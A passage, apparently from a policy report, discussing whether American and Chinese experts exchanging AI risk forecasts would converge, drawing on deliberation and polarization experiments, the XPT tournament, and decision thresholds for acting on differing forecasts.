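The people who know most about a dispute may be the hardest to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event on whether AI could destroy humanity, which included a talk, a moderated conversation and questions. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

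| Earlier acquaintance with the subject | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups' estimates were similar at first but slightly further apart after an hour of shared argument. The newcomers also gained the most confidence. This is weak evidence, since Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates. Still, the result is consistent with the XPT. Specialists on a US–China panel have probably heard the main arguments already, and officials who attend a presentation may shift much further than the panel did.

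Political scientists have run better-controlled experiments on people from opposing camps, mostly American ones, and the results depend heavily on how the groups were composed. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss subjects including a climate treaty in groups drawn from a single city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and opinions within each group varied less. The XPT had a similar stage, in which superforecasters and experts held separate discussions. If American and Chinese delegates each hold a long meeting of their own before the joint session, the two sides may arrive further apart than if they had not met separately. Organisers who collect first estimates by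 nationality should therefore do so before either side meets.

Mixed groups have done better. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) reported on more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five national issues in small moderated groups. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on policy and disliked each other less. Mere exposure to the other side's views can increase polarization. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other political side for a month. Republicans became substantially more conservative, while Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats was not statistically significant.

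The experiment most like a joint forecast is in *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018). Liberals and conservatives looked at a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and forecast the amount of ice years later. When they could see estimates from both camps, both sides became more accurate and the gap between them disappeared. But when the screen showed party logos or participants' political identities, they learned less from each other and the gap tended to remain. An organiser of a US–China panel could easily apply this by leaving flags and affiliations off the charts.

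People can judge an argument differently when it comes from a rival nation. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Jewish Israelis a real plan their own government had drafted. Participants liked it less when told it came from the Palestinians. If American and Chinese experts react like this, they could give less weight to a sound reason for a shorter timeline because a rival offered it. That is another reason to circulate arguments without names.

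None of these experiments involved national experts with instructions, budgets or secrets to protect. The volunteers could change their minds freely, so the results are probably closer to the best rivals could manage than to what they would typically do. No published experiment seems to have asked American and Chinese specialists to exchange AI forecasts and measured the gap before and after. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect a well-run exchange to clear up some misunderstandings, modestly narrow gaps on near-term measurable questions, and leave most of the dispute about distant dates unchanged. The XPT did not produce a common timeline even among people with much less at stake, so an organiser has little basis for promising governments one.

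### Using a forecast that has not converged

A gap between two forecasts matters only if it changes what someone should do. Karger advises testing a decision with each group's forecast to see whether the answer changes. When the economist Matt Clancy estimated whether the benefits of science outweigh its risks, his results depended heavily on whether he used the experts' or the superforecasters' figures, which is a reason to be unsure about the conclusion.

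Governments could use a joint forecast without resolving every disagreement in it. Suppose American experts put the probability of a dangerous capability by 2030 at 60 percent and Chinese experts put it at 10 percent. Preparing inspection methods might cost 1 unit and save 20 if the capability arrives, which makes it worthwhile at any probability above 5 percent, so both governments should do it. A measure that costs 1 unit and would save 4 is worthwhile only above 25 percent, so the two forecasts would lead to different decisions. The two sides need to resolve their disagreement only for measures with thresholds between 10 and 60 percent. Negotiators could sort their proposals this way in an afternoon, before either side tries to persuade the other.

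The XPT offers some evidence that people can agree on what to do about a risk while disagreeing about its size. Participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among threats to humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, before and after the tournament, though their estimates of its danger differed roughly tenfold. The only exception was a third question, about dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, where the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in the final survey. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have favored AI on the first two questions because they thought it was neglected, not because they thought it was the greatest danger.

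Karger also compares such forecasts to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked American economists about growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The published answers give everyone else a common starting point, and changes in them are informative, even though nobody expects the economists to agree. Tracking American and Chinese forecasts separately could do the same for AI, even if the two never converged. If the Chinese median date for some capability moved five years earlier between January and June while the American one stayed the same, American officials would have a specific change to ask about.

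Publishing both numbers in one place also lets each government know what the other has seen, which a private exchange can't guarantee. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two players gain only by acting together, and confirm their plan with messages that occasionally get lost. However many confirmations arrive, neither player can safely act, because neither can be sure that the other received the last one. Two governments that pass forecasts through intermediaries have a milder version of this problem, since each must wonder what the other has seen and whether it took the figures seriously. A document that both publish on the same morning removes the first doubt, but each government would still have to decide whether the other side's experts were sincere.
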